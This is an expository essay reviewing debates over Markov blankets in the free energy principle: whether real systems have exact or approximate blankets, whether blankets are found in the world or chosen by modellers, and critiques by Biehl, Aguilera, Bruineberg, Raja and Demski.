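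Once the graph is known, finding the best inside by some measure takes a further search. In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson studied the similar problem of choosing variables from which to predict an outcome. To find the best set of a fixed size, one may have to test every set of that size, because no shortcut is certain to find it. Under mild assumptions, however, discarding variables one at a time leads to the smallest set that predicts as well as all the variables together. The difficulty of the search therefore depends heavily on what one is looking for. It concerns only the work of searching, so a system could have a single best boundary that is very hard to find.

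### Which variables?

A variable's boundary depends on which of the seven variables we record. If we don't record variable 3, the chain stays the same, but the boundary of 4 changes from {3, 5} to {2, 5} because 2 is now the nearest recorded variable on that side.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, shows how much the choice of variables can matter in a less artificial system. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse. One of them forms spots, which feed on the other, grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson computed an edge around each spot, then measured the mutual information between the average concentration in its core and the average in a ring just outside. Mutual information is how much knowing one average helps predict the other, and it is zero when knowing one doesn't help at all.

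The dependence between inside and outside was 0.075 when Pearson took no account of the edge. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered it to 0.061, but conditioning on the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge, raised it to 0.130. The flux is a common effect of inside and outside, just as a car's failure to start is a common effect of its battery and its fuel. Flux depends on the difference between the two sides, so once it is known, a high concentration on one side is evidence of a high concentration on the other.

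A thicker blanket worked much better. Pearson combined the flux with summaries of a band of the surrounding field, then measured the dependence between the core and a ring beyond the band. When the band was about as thick as a spot's radius, almost no dependence remained. So even for the same spot and edge, the quality of the blanket depends on which quantities someone chooses to record there.

Pearson then placed disks of the same size in the gaps between spots. Bands around these disks screened them off too, and the bands could be thinner. So a patch of background can have a blanket too. Diffusion acts locally, so a thick enough band around any region will tend to separate it from what lies beyond.

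### At what grain?

A coarser description can make blankets appear or disappear. Suppose a staircase light has a switch on each floor and is on when the two switches are in different positions. If people leave the switches up or down at random, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but knowing both tells you for certain. Liu and Liu call this kind of effect synergy. A description that includes only the upstairs switch makes the light look independent of its surroundings, so it seems to need no blanket.

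Summarising the blanket can have the opposite effect and make a blanket that was exact at the fine grain only approximate. Suppose we replace 3 and 5 in the chain with their average. If the probabilities for 4 depend only on that average, it screens off 4 as well as the separate values did. But if 4 follows 3 more closely than 5, the average is not enough, because variable 2 then provides extra information about how the total divides between 3 and 5, and hence about 4.

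Both examples illustrate a general rule. As Pearson notes, summarising the inside or the outside can hide a dependence between them but cannot create one, whereas summarising the blanket may do so. A dependence between the averages inside and outside a spot is therefore good evidence that the full regions are dependent, given the same blanket variables. Pearson cautions that it does not show that a more detailed blanket would fail.

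### In how many pieces?

Pearl's definition allows the inside to be in separate pieces. For example, variables 1 and 7, at opposite ends of the chain, together have the boundary {2, 6}, with 3, 4 and 5 outside. If such sets count, the number of insides with something beyond their boundary rises from 24 to 70 for this chain, and from 206 to 891,270 for a chain of 20 variables.

Requiring the members of an inside to be connected in the graph would exclude candidates such as {1, 7}, which few people would call a thing. It would not necessarily exclude systems whose parts are far apart in space, since two robots with a private radio link are neighbours in the graph even at opposite ends of a pitch. But the definition of a blanket does not include this requirement, and adding it still leaves 24 candidates in the short chain.

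The pair {1, 7} also has the same boundary as {3, 4, 5}, with the internal and external states swapped. A blanket alone does not determine which states are internal and which are external, though Friston writes that its existence "induces a partition" into the two. Removing 2 and 6 from the chain leaves three pieces: 1, {3, 4, 5} and 7. There are six ways to call some of these pieces internal and the rest external, and {2, 6} is a blanket under all six.

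Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states does not remove the ambiguity. His rules about which states may influence which stay the same if internal and external states switch places and sensory and active states do too. From the world's side, the organism's active states are sensory and its sensory states are active. Beck and Ramstead accept this symmetry and encountered it in a simulation of a burning fuse, where the state of the environment tracked the position of the flame better than the internal states did.

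### Many blankets, but not necessarily equal ones

Blankets are plentiful wherever direct links are sparse. If all seven variables are linked to one another, no choice of inside leaves any variables beyond its boundary. In the chain, 70 choices of inside do, and with no links at all the number would be 126, which is every possible set except the empty one and the whole. The free energy principle relies on sparse coupling for a blanket to exist, but in these examples sparse coupling produces many blankets.

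Some blankets can mark out better units of description than others. Suppose the links between 3, 4 and 5 are so strong that the three variables nearly always move together, while all the other links are weak. The graph and the list of 70 insides stay the same, but an observer could now replace 3, 4 and 5 with a single number and lose very little, which would not work for 5, 6 and 7. The list of blankets misses this difference because it depends only on which links exist. Similarly, Pearson's spots and the empty disks both have blankets, but the dependence between a spot and its surroundings extends further.

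Beck and Ramstead defend using blankets to define objects, but they say that a blanket indicates only "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They point out that if a fixed blanket were enough to make something an object, any segment of an unburnt fuse would qualify, regardless of its temperature or where the flame was. They conclude that identifying the flame requires an additional principle, and they propose simplicity.

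## Do real systems have exact blankets, or only approximate ones?

In the chain of seven variables, a missing link meant conditional independence by definition. In a physical system, it is usually easier to find out which parts act on each other than which are conditionally independent. But parts that never act on each other directly are often still dependent given whatever lies between them, so anyone who claims the system has a blanket has to show the independence separately.

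### Rain on two fields

Two neighbouring fields get wet when it rains and dry out slowly afterwards. Neither field affects the other, so only the rain connects them. Even if you know whether it is raining now, the wetness of the first field is still evidence about the wetness of the second. If the sky is clear and the first field is soaked, it probably rained yesterday, so the second field is probably soaked too. The first field stops being evidence about the second only if you know the rainfall record.

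A model with three variables has the same structure. Each variable decays towards zero at a rate of 1 and receives its own random noise, with a variance of 2 per unit of time. The middle variable, b, pushes x and y with strength p, and they push back with strength q:

dx/dt = −x + pb + noise

db/dt = −b + q(x + y) + noise

dy/dt = −y + pb + noise

Take the case of the fields first, with p = 1 and q = 0. In the steady state the variances and covariances no longer change, so setting their rates of change to zero gives their values. The variance of b is 1, the variances of x and y are 1.5, and all three covariances are 0.5. The covariance that remains between x and y for someone who knows b is

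cov(x, y | b) = 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0.25.

Dividing by the remaining variance of x and y, which is 1.25, gives a partial correlation of 0.2. So the values of b at one moment are not enough to separate the two sides, which means b is not a state blanket.

If all the pushes are mutual, with p = q = 0.5, the remaining covariance is exactly zero. The general formula is

cov(x, y | b) = (p² − q²) / [4(1 − pq + q²)],

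which is zero only when p and q are equal in size. Two effects cancel at that point. Both outer variables carry traces of b's past, which makes them rise and fall together. But both also push b, so for someone who knows b they are rival explanations of its value, like the flat battery and the empty tank.

Suppose an observer knows the whole path of b, before and after the moment in question. If q = 0, the path is a known input to x and to y. The rest of their movement comes from separate noise, so they are independent, and b is a path blanket. If q is not zero, the path of b is also a noisy record of the sum x + y. The observer then knows roughly what x and y add up to and can infer from a high x that y is probably low, so x and y are not independent.

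| b pushes x and y | x and y push back | Partial correlation given b now | Given b's whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |

The top system has a path blanket but no state blanket, and the bottom one has a state blanket but no path blanket. The middle two have neither, although x and y are close to independent in both. In all four systems, x and y affect each other only through b, if at all.

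### Four variables that break the rule

Friston argued in 2019 that sparse coupling, in which inside and outside interact only through intermediate variables, produces a blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that researchers were using two definitions of a blanket as if they were one. The first restricts which variables may influence which, while the second requires internal and external states to be independent in the steady state, given the sensory and active states.

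Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other by solving for the steady state of two small linear systems. Each system has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The first follows Friston's rules about which variables may influence which, and every permitted influence has a strength of −2/3. Its internal and external variables still have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket. In the family of systems that contains this one, the dependence vanishes only at a few isolated values of the coupling strength. In the second system, the internal and external variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, yet they are exactly independent given the blanket.

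Biehl and colleagues also refute the proof in *Life as we know it* that internal states appear to infer external ones. In their counterexamples, both definitions are satisfied, but the guess that the internal states supposedly encode can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. Later versions of the theory attach the guess to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. That avoids the counterexamples, but the blanket alone then determines the guess, and Biehl and colleagues ask in what sense the internal states encode it.

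In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) conceded the point about the two definitions. They replied that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, which early formulations had not made explicit. They also recommended a form of motion that satisfies both, in which no solenoidal flow couples the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates, like tea round a stirred cup, without carrying the system towards more probable states.

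This reply protects the theorem, but it turns the blanket from a result into an assumption. The claim "anything that exists has a blanket" becomes "if a thing has a blanket of the right kind, the theorem applies to it." Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) accept this in *On Bayesian Mechanics* when they call the free energy principle "only a theory of everything that features a Markov blanket". How much of the world has such a blanket is then an open question, which counterexamples with four variables cannot settle.

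### How narrow is the valid range?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) studied this question in linear systems with random noise and weak couplings, the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium and still allow exact calculation. They assumed Friston's rules about which states may influence which others, and asked when the other two requirements follow, namely a state blanket and the absence of circulation between the four kinds of state.

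Expanding the solution in powers of the coupling strength shows that every such system has a blanket at first order. At second order, the inside and outside become dependent because the blanket variables drive both. The size of this dependence is found by multiplying the strength with which each blanket variable drives the inside by the strength with which it drives the outside, then adding up the products. The sum is zero only if the products happen to cancel or if the wiring is special, as in a one-way ring from the world to the senses, the inside, the actions and back to the world. With stronger coupling, even the ring generally lacks a blanket.

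The error is small when the couplings are very weak. If b influences x and y with a strength of 0.1 and they do not influence b, the covariance remaining between x and y given b is 0.0025. Aguilera and colleagues accept that a blanket may be a fair approximation in such cases.

Their second requirement is harder to meet. Circulation between the four kinds of state disappears only if any influence between them is equally strong in both directions. Many influences in nature run one way. A sunflower, for example, turns towards the sun without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things depend on such asymmetries to keep their insides different from their surroundings and to regulate what crosses between the two.

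They also questioned what the principle implies about a system that meets its conditions. They compared the most likely external state, given the blanket, with the path that the free energy gradient predicts for it. In a simulation with six variables, the prediction drifted away like a random walk, and in another it did so even when the noise was a hundred times smaller. Ramstead and colleagues reply that these linear systems only settle towards a fixed point, so the internal states have nothing to track, and that small linear systems are edge cases.

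Friston, Heins and colleagues looked for a blanket in a chaotic system in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021). They coupled two Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for their chaotic behaviour, through one variable of each, and found a blanket after approximating the steady state with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues tested the same equations without the approximation. They ran ten million trajectories and estimated the mutual information between the remaining variables of the two systems, given the two coupling variables. It was clearly above zero, and it fell almost to zero when they uncoupled the systems. Aguilera and colleagues note that the 2021 paper claimed a blanket only for the approximation, not for the true system.

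Their other test used an Ising model with six spins, each pointing up or down. When influence between spins was equal in both directions, the system reached equilibrium and had an exact blanket. They then made the influences random and unequal, in 10,000 configurations. They measured how far each system was from equilibrium by how easily one could tell a film of it from the same film run backwards. The further the systems were from equilibrium, the more their insides and outsides depended on each other given the blanket. Six variables is very few, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether large systems behave differently.

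### Does size help?

Defenders of the principle think real systems have exact blankets. According to their sparse coupling conjecture, in any sufficiently large, nonlinear system with a steady state, parts that do not directly influence each other are also conditionally independent.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that sparse coupling alone does not guarantee a blanket, and derived the exact condition for one when the steady state is Gaussian. The condition concerns an external state and an internal state that do not directly influence each other. For every other variable, the circulation that couples it to the external state is multiplied by a measure of its direct statistical link to the internal state. The two states are conditionally independent if these products sum to zero.

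Heins and Da Costa argue that this should usually happen in large systems where interactions are local. Each state then has only a few neighbours, so both lists of numbers consist mostly of zeros and are unlikely to have non-zero entries in the same place. If each list has three non-zero entries placed at random, the chance that none coincide is 29 per cent when the lists have ten entries and 99 per cent when they have a thousand. They add that they are assuming real systems are local in this sense.

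But the entries are not placed at random when interactions are local. Two states on either side of a thin boundary share the boundary states as neighbours. Making the system larger adds many pairs of states that are far apart and hardly related, but it does not change the pairs at the boundary. Suppose we attach a thousand more variables in a line behind x and another thousand behind y, each driven only by the one before it. With p = 1 and q = 0, the covariance between x and y given b is still 0.25, so b is still not a state blanket.

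Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, proves a weaker statement that allows for such exceptions. He sums Heins and Da Costa's products over all pairs of internal and external states and calls the result the blanket index. A weak blanket needs only a small index, which is meant to ensure that most pairs are conditionally independent. A small index doesn't guarantee this, since large positive and negative terms could cancel. For systems with a steady state and processes at many different speeds, he shows that the probability of a weak blanket at some timescale approaches one as the number of variables grows. Fast exchanges across the boundary average out, and the slow variables that define the system stay distinct from their surroundings.

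Based on this result, Ramstead and colleagues write that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, noting that even a teaspoon of water contains some 10²³ molecules. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the boundary in some of the more interesting cases is a weak Markov blanket rather than a strict one. The two sides therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, since the critics show that very few possible systems have exact blankets, while the defenders show that nearly all have approximate ones.

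The teaspoon example also shows that the conditions for a weak blanket are easy to meet. If size and local interaction are enough, one half of the water has a blanket separating it from the other half. Pearson's 2026 study of the Gray–Scott model similarly found blankets around empty patches of background.

### Blankets made of histories

The other reply, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), defines a thing by the independence of internal and external *paths*, rather than states at a single moment, given the path of the blanket. It no longer assumes a steady state. Beck and Ramstead give the intuition that an observer who knows the blanket's path can treat it as a known force driving two separate systems.

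Under Friston's rules about influence, the internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's whole path, provided that their starting values are also independent given the blanket or lie so far back that they no longer matter. This can be shown by dividing time into very short steps. At each step, the new internal and active values depend on the old internal, sensory and active ones, plus fresh noise. The new external and sensory values depend on the old external, sensory and active ones, plus separate noise. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step contributes one factor with no external states and one with no internal states. For a given blanket path, the product therefore splits into an internal part and an external part, which makes the two histories independent. This holds whether the couplings are strong, weak,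 linear or chaotic.

The mutual version of the three-variable system breaks these rules because x and y both influence b. In Friston's scheme, a blanket variable may be influenced from the inside or from the outside, but not from both. Where neighbours influence each other in both directions, a path blanket has to be two layers thick, with one layer in contact with each side. In the chain of seven, this makes the path blanket of variable 4 {2, 3, 5, 6} instead of {3, 5}. Of the 24 connected stretches that have a blanket and something beyond it, 19 still do when the blanket is two layers thick.

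So path blankets remove the critics' main objection, but they have drawbacks. Without a steady state, the definition doesn't specify which conditions are normal for the system, and Ramstead and colleagues grant that this version doesn't specify the form of the system's motion. A path blanket is also defined only over a particular period. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) requires an object to be distinguishable from the rest of the system over the period of observation, which could be the hour before a cell divides or the hour after. Because path blankets follow from the pattern of influence alone, every region with a suitable border has one, whether or not anything holds the region together.

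### How loose a boundary?

If we required exact state blankets, we might reach the strange conclusion that a magnet at a constant temperature has a boundary but a bacterium doesn't. In the examples above, exact blankets appear most reliably where influence is equal in both directions and the system is at equilibrium, whereas a living cell keeps itself away from equilibrium. Some systems out of equilibrium do have exact blankets, including those of the form that Friston, Da Costa and Parr described, but nobody has shown that cells are among them.

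Under a relaxed standard, the bacterium has a blanket again. But someone must decide how much dependence to allow, and that choice changes how many blankets they find in the same system. In the three-variable system with p = 1 and q = 0, any variable could be proposed as the blanket between the other two. The partial correlation that remains between those two is 0.20 if the proposed blanket is b and 0.32 if it is x or y. An observer who tolerates no dependence therefore finds no blankets, one who tolerates 0.25 finds one, and one who tolerates 0.35 finds three.

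If blankets come in degrees, the claim by Kirchhoff and colleagues that a cell ceases to exist when its blanket deteriorates also needs a threshold, which the mathematics does not provide.

The choice of variables matters in the same way. Sakthivadivel explains that a blanket is weak because "we only need blankets on the ones we wish to measure". Suppose a biologist records the salt concentration on both sides of a cell membrane, along with the state of the channels that let salt through. The channels' history might separate the two concentrations quite well. If the biologist also records temperature, the separation fails, because heat crosses the membrane whether the channels are open or shut. The biologist can leave temperature out or add the membrane's temperature to the blanket. Either choice may be sensible for a given experiment, and the cell is the same under both.

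## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the modeller?

Two biologists may arrive at different Markov blankets for the same cell if one records its temperature and the other leaves it out. At least one of them is wrong if a blanket is a part of the cell, but the difference is unsurprising if a blanket is a feature of a model, because their models include different variables. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers have slid from treating blankets as features of models to treating them as parts of organisms, and that the mathematics does not justify this.

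### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

A *Pearl blanket* belongs to a statistical model and consists of the variables needed to estimate another variable. Bruineberg and colleagues compare it to a contour line, which exists only on a map. A *Friston blanket* is a boundary in the world between a system and its surroundings. It is more like a river, which would be there without the map.

Writers easily slip from treating a Markov blanket as a modeller's description to treating it as a real boundary. In a 2018 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Micah Allen and Friston write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which commits them to very little. A page later, they write that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". This implies that a system can lose its blanket and fall apart, which makes no sense if the blanket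 is only part of the modeller's description. Other papers state that a blanket "induces" conditional independence, but that independence is part of the definition of a blanket, so a blanket can't cause it.

The philosopher Andy Clark makes the more careful claim that finding a Markov blanket indicates "some kind of boundary" in the system, much as tightly packed contour lines on a map indicate a cliff. Bruineberg and colleagues have little objection to this, but point out that it depends on a close fit between the model and the system.

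"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" distinguishes two research projects. In inference *with* a model, someone uses a model to estimate something hidden, as when a neuroscientist estimates brain activity from a scan or an animal estimates what is behind a bush from a rustle. Markov blankets simplify the calculation here, and nobody takes them to be parts of the brain or the bush. In inference *within* a model, a researcher starts with a network or a collection of particles, as Friston did with the primordial soup, and asks when one part of it comes to infer the state of another. The blanket is then supposed to separate an agent from its environment, with the scientist only observing.

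Bruineberg and colleagues accept such simulations as toy models. Biologists have used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, to make ideas about living things precise, without claiming that real organisms are grids. They object that many writers on active inference claim more than this.

### Relabelling one variable

An early version of the article returns to the network of 18 hidden variables in which a blanket reduced the work of estimation. With variable 10 as the inside, the blanket is {4, 5, 9, 11, 15, 16}. Bruineberg and colleagues then label variable 9 as the inside instead. As a result, variable 10 becomes part of the blanket, variable 3 moves from the outside into the blanket, and variable 4 moves from the blanket to the outside. As with the chain of seven variables, the network alone does not determine what is inside.

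The network also contains two observed variables, which provide the data for estimating the hidden ones. Under both labellings these variables are external states, even though "sensory" states are supposed to be the ones an agent observes.

A boundary can depend on a modeller's choice and still be something people discover. A river's catchment, for example, is all the land that drains to a chosen point on the river. If a hydrologist picks a point further downstream, the catchment grows, but once the point is picked, the shape of the land determines the rest. However, the shape of the land gives no reason to pick one point over another, and someone who hopes to learn which of the nested blankets has the agent as its interior needs a reason to pick one.

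### The doctor's hammer

The main example in the published article is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, and neurons in the spinal cord respond by making the leg kick. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, or somebody else can move it by kicking it. Bruineberg and colleagues draw these influences as a small network:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement

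patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons

someone else's kick → leg movement

If the inside is the motor command from the patient's brain, then by Pearl's rule its blanket contains its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the activity of the spinal neurons), and that child's other parent (the hammer). The hammer belongs because it is evidence about the command once the spinal activity is known. If the spinal neurons have fired and no hammer has struck, the patient probably sent a command.

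Friston's 2013 procedure classes a blanket variable as sensory if an external state influences it. The doctor's intention is external and moves the hammer, so the hammer becomes one of the patient's sensory states. Other choices of inside do no better:

| Inside | Blanket | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | doctor's intention, leg movement, kick |
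| spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, kick | both intentions |
| patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons | hammer, leg movement, kick | doctor's intention |
| the same three and the leg movement | hammer, kick | doctor's intention |

When the spinal neurons are the internal states, the patient's intention is external, just as the doctor's is. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the stranger's kick would then be one of the active states. In the early version, they ask whether the spinal neurons infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer, and remark that neurons that did so would be a very unusual agent. Even when everything that belongs to the patient is internal, as in the last row, the blanket consists of a hammer and another person's foot.

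Leaving out a child's other parents would exclude the hammer, and several papers describe sensory states simply as the parents of internal states and active states as their children. But without the hammer, the remaining variables no longer screen off the motor command, so the boundary is no longer drawn by conditional independence.

A better reply is that the model is too crude, because hammers don't touch spinal neurons. If the modeller adds a variable for the stretch of the tendon, between the hammer and the neurons, that variable replaces the hammer in the blanket, and the hammer is outside the patient, where it belongs. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the example much less strange, but the hammer left the blanket because the modeller added a variable to the diagram.

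### Which variables, and how finely?

Bruineberg and colleagues consider this dependence on the model an even more serious problem than the hammer. In the chain of seven variables, leaving one variable unrecorded changed a blanket. They add that the choice of variables depends on what the model is for. In their example of a burglar alarm, a neighbour phones the owner when the alarm goes off. An owner who only wants to know whether there has been a burglary can reasonably leave whether the neighbour's phone is charged out of the model.

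Bayesian model selection, a standard way to choose between such models, favours a model that predicts the data well without needless variables. It gives a principled answer for a given set of data, but somebody has chosen which data to collect. Brain scans that measure small blocks of tissue, for example, cannot reveal a blanket around a single neuron. In the soup simulation, Friston built the graph from electrochemical influences alone and ignored the forces by which the particles push and pull one another. Friston and coauthors accept the general point about choice, writing in *Parcels and particles* that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition".

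The philosopher Michael Anderson doubts that a modeller can escape the problem by making the model as fine as possible. If the brain has access only to its nearest cause, a finer model will always include a nearer one. As the model gets finer, the nearest cause shifts from the hammer to the tendon, then to a nerve, and then to the chemicals at the last synapse or the ions at the last gate.

Anderson's regress does seem to converge, though. In a system where influence is local, each refinement of the model brings the blanket closer to the edge of whatever the modeller chose as the inside. The blanket ends up at the brain's surface if the modeller chose the brain, or at the skin if the modeller chose the whole patient. A very fine model would therefore stop the blanket from jumping between the hammer and the tendon, which answers part of the criticism. But the stable boundary would be roughly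 the outline the modeller drew at the start.

### The dilemma

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to draw philosophical conclusions from blankets faces a dilemma. One option is to keep to Pearl blankets, which are useful and harmless but imply nothing about where an organism or a mind ends. The other is to claim that blankets are real boundaries, which requires premises about how the mathematics corresponds to the world. Those premises, they write, "may in the end be doing all of the interesting work themselves".

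Bruineberg and colleagues consider one such premise, the literalist view that the world simply is a network of systems, each made up of finer networks. They call this a "blanket-oriented ontology" and allow that it could be philosophically interesting, but an argument about boundaries would have to assume it and so couldn't also establish it. *Multiscale integration* (2019) claims not to decide such questions in advance, because it is "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". The early version of Bruineberg and colleagues' critique disputes this by quoting another passage by Ramstead and colleagues, about "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", and argues that if an author can place the blanket, the organism has not carved it out.

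A more moderate realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries without being identical to them. This view requires a reason to trust one model over another, and once we have that reason, it is unclear what the blanket adds. One proposal is to count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. But Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed that an engine with a Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the engine's speed, can also be described as minimising free energy. An instrumentalist avoids these difficulties by treating blankets only as useful descriptions, a position that Bruineberg and colleagues find less problematic but also less interesting.

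Needing extra premises isn't a defect in itself. A surveyor who uses geometry to measure a field assumes that light travels in straight lines, and the measurement is still sound. The second half of the dilemma is therefore a problem mainly for people who thought the mathematics alone could settle where an organism ends, and the article quotes some who did.

### Replies and counter-replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 35 commentaries. One argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect that blankets are mere instruments.

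This is a good answer to the relabelling example. A catchment also depends on a choice and on assumptions about how water flows. But someone who accepts this answer can no longer use blankets to decide whether the cell, the person or the firm is the agent, because the theory was never meant for that.

Several commentators resist the sharp division between the two kinds of blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum from instrumental to ontological readings, though they agree that using an instrumental reading to support claims about what exists is dangerous. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, argues that blankets need not be mere tools, and that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment. The paper grants that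 answering this question requires a metaphysical foundation. Another commentary, *Markov blankets* (2022), maintains that the distinction comes from the old debate between scientific realists and instrumentalists, and that some realist commitments require an account of how a physical system implements the model.

Dengsø, Robertson and Constant (2022), in *Markov blankets and the preformationist assumption*, see a risk in assuming that organism and environment are already conditionally independent. They compare this assumption to preformationism, the theory that an embryo starts as a tiny, complete animal and only has to grow. On the accounts they have in mind, interaction with the environment helps to produce and maintain the organism as something separate. A blanket that a modeller finds in a finished organism would then describe the outcome of that process without explaining it.

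Ramstead challenges the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets most directly, arguing that both are the same mathematical object, a statement of conditional independence, which researchers use in different modelling contexts. Thomas Parr and Friston make the related point that, because blankets are defined by probabilities, one can identify them only within a model that has a probability distribution, whether the model describes a fixed situation or one that changes over time.

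In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) give "a resounding no" to the question of whether Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same. Part of their evidence is a remark by Friston, Da Costa and Parr about processes without memory. In such a process, the present state screens off the past from the future, so it is a Pearl blanket. Yet Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that such states are not blankets of the steady-state density, the distribution that matters to them. Friston blankets also require a particular pattern of influence between the four kinds of state. There are several ways to extend conditional independence to systems that change over time, and Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Friston's is not simply the natural one.

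Ramstead seems to have the stronger mathematical argument. The steady-state density describes a system at one moment, whereas a distribution over many moments covers its past and future. Each distribution has its own Pearl blankets. Friston chooses one of these distributions and adds restrictions, so a Friston blanket is formally a special case of a Pearl blanket. But if there is only one kind of blanket, and it exists only within a model, the claim that an organism dies when it loses its blanket still needs a further premise.

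### The Markov blanket trick

Vicente Raja, Michael Anderson and three colleagues had already gone further in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), which Bruineberg and colleagues cite among the works that deny that the free energy principle is a general unifying principle. The "trick" is to draw a blanket around something and then describe the inside as inferring the outside. Raja and colleagues argue that because one can do this almost anywhere, the principle extends Bayesian inference to every domain without revealing anything about them. They also argue that active inference presupposes the successful perception and action it was supposed to explain.

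Four of the five also wrote a commentary on the 2022 article. They had expected Bruineberg and colleagues to announce, like the child in Hans Christian Andersen's story, that the emperor has no clothes. Bruineberg and colleagues replied that their title referred to the unease of bystanders who cannot tell whether they are missing something, and that their article had asked what kind of clothes the emperor was supposed to be wearing.

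Ramstead's answer about the single mathematical object also bears on the charge of trickery. If a blanket is only a statement of conditional independence, applying it widely is no more a trick than calculating averages for almost anything. But the people in a lift have an average height, and that doesn't make them a group with aims of its own. Similarly, the blankets around empty patches in Pearson's chemical simulation are real as statistics, but they are poor evidence that the patches infer anything.

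### An agent that moves

Sam Eisenstat found a different difficulty, concerning agents whose movements depend on what they meet. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, published it in 2023.

Suppose a beetle lives on a long strip of squares, and a model has one variable for the contents of each square at each moment. If the beetle stays still, its square is the inside. If it moves one square to the right every minute, the inside can move on the same schedule. But suppose it steps left or right each minute, towards whichever side smells more strongly of food. After ten steps, it could be on any of eleven squares. An inside that includes all eleven will contain the beetle, but also ten squares without it, and any smaller set may miss the beetle. So no fixed set of variables contains the whole beetle and nothing else.

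A blanket is a property of a probability distribution, whatever values the variables turn out to have, so watching where the beetle goes does not help to find the boundary. Once an observer knows every value, no variable provides further information about any other, and every set is trivially a blanket.

The modeller could instead include a variable for the state of the beetle, wherever it is. A blanket is then easy to draw, but the modeller has already picked out the beetle. Demski concluded that attempts to define agents by their blankets were doomed, since a model that makes the blanket possible already contains the agent. The argument leads to much the same conclusion as Bruineberg and colleagues' dilemma, without any claims about life or free energy.

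John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow because it allowed only *structural* blankets, sets of nodes that cut the original graph in two. But a blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent, including one calculated from many others. For the beetle, these variables might be the temperature and light at its surface. Their values depend on the contents of all the squares, because one has to find the beetle first. They could still screen off the beetle from its surroundings, even though no fixed set of squares does.

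Wentworth then granted part of the original argument. Someone who does not know where the agent is may not know which derived variables to use either, so the simplest version of the approach lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski thought this conceded too much, because a person can know that surface temperature and light form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

Both points seem right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A modeller can define "the light at the beetle's surface" without knowing which square the beetle is on, but still needs a rule for recognising a beetle, which the definition of a blanket doesn't provide. In their method for tracking moving blankets, Beck and Ramstead try to learn from data which variables belong to the object at each moment.

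Demski later added a note to the post acknowledging that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption, that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model of the world. Without that assumption, blankets can follow moving agents after all. Demski had made it because he wanted an agent's boundary to have inputs and outputs, which are causal concepts.

Derived variables make cause and effect harder to identify. An experimenter who wants to know what happens when more light reaches the beetle's eye could switch on a lamp or carry the beetle to a brighter square. The derived variable takes the same value either way, but carrying the beetle may also bring it closer to food. "The effect of more light at the eye" is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter specifies how to increase the light. Friston's distinction between sensory and active states has the same problem, because it depends on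 the direction of influence, which conditional independence alone does not determine.

One suggested repair is to build a second, coarser causal model from the derived variables and require that it match the detailed one. Whenever someone changes a variable in the coarse model, every corresponding change in the detailed model should have the same coarse result. The beetle's light would fail this test on its own, but might pass if the coarse model also included the beetle's position. The repair would restore inputs and outputs, but many derived variables won't meet this condition.

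### When the modeller is the agent

The agent itself, rather than a scientist, might choose the variables. In a commentary printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett propose a third kind of blanket, a *cognitive* one, which an agent uses to represent the line between itself and the world. The agent would find this line by testing what it can and cannot control. Yon and Corlett cite some evidence that people do this: they feel more in control when they believe they could have acted differently and changed the outcome, and they seem to try exploratory actions when judging whether they control an event.

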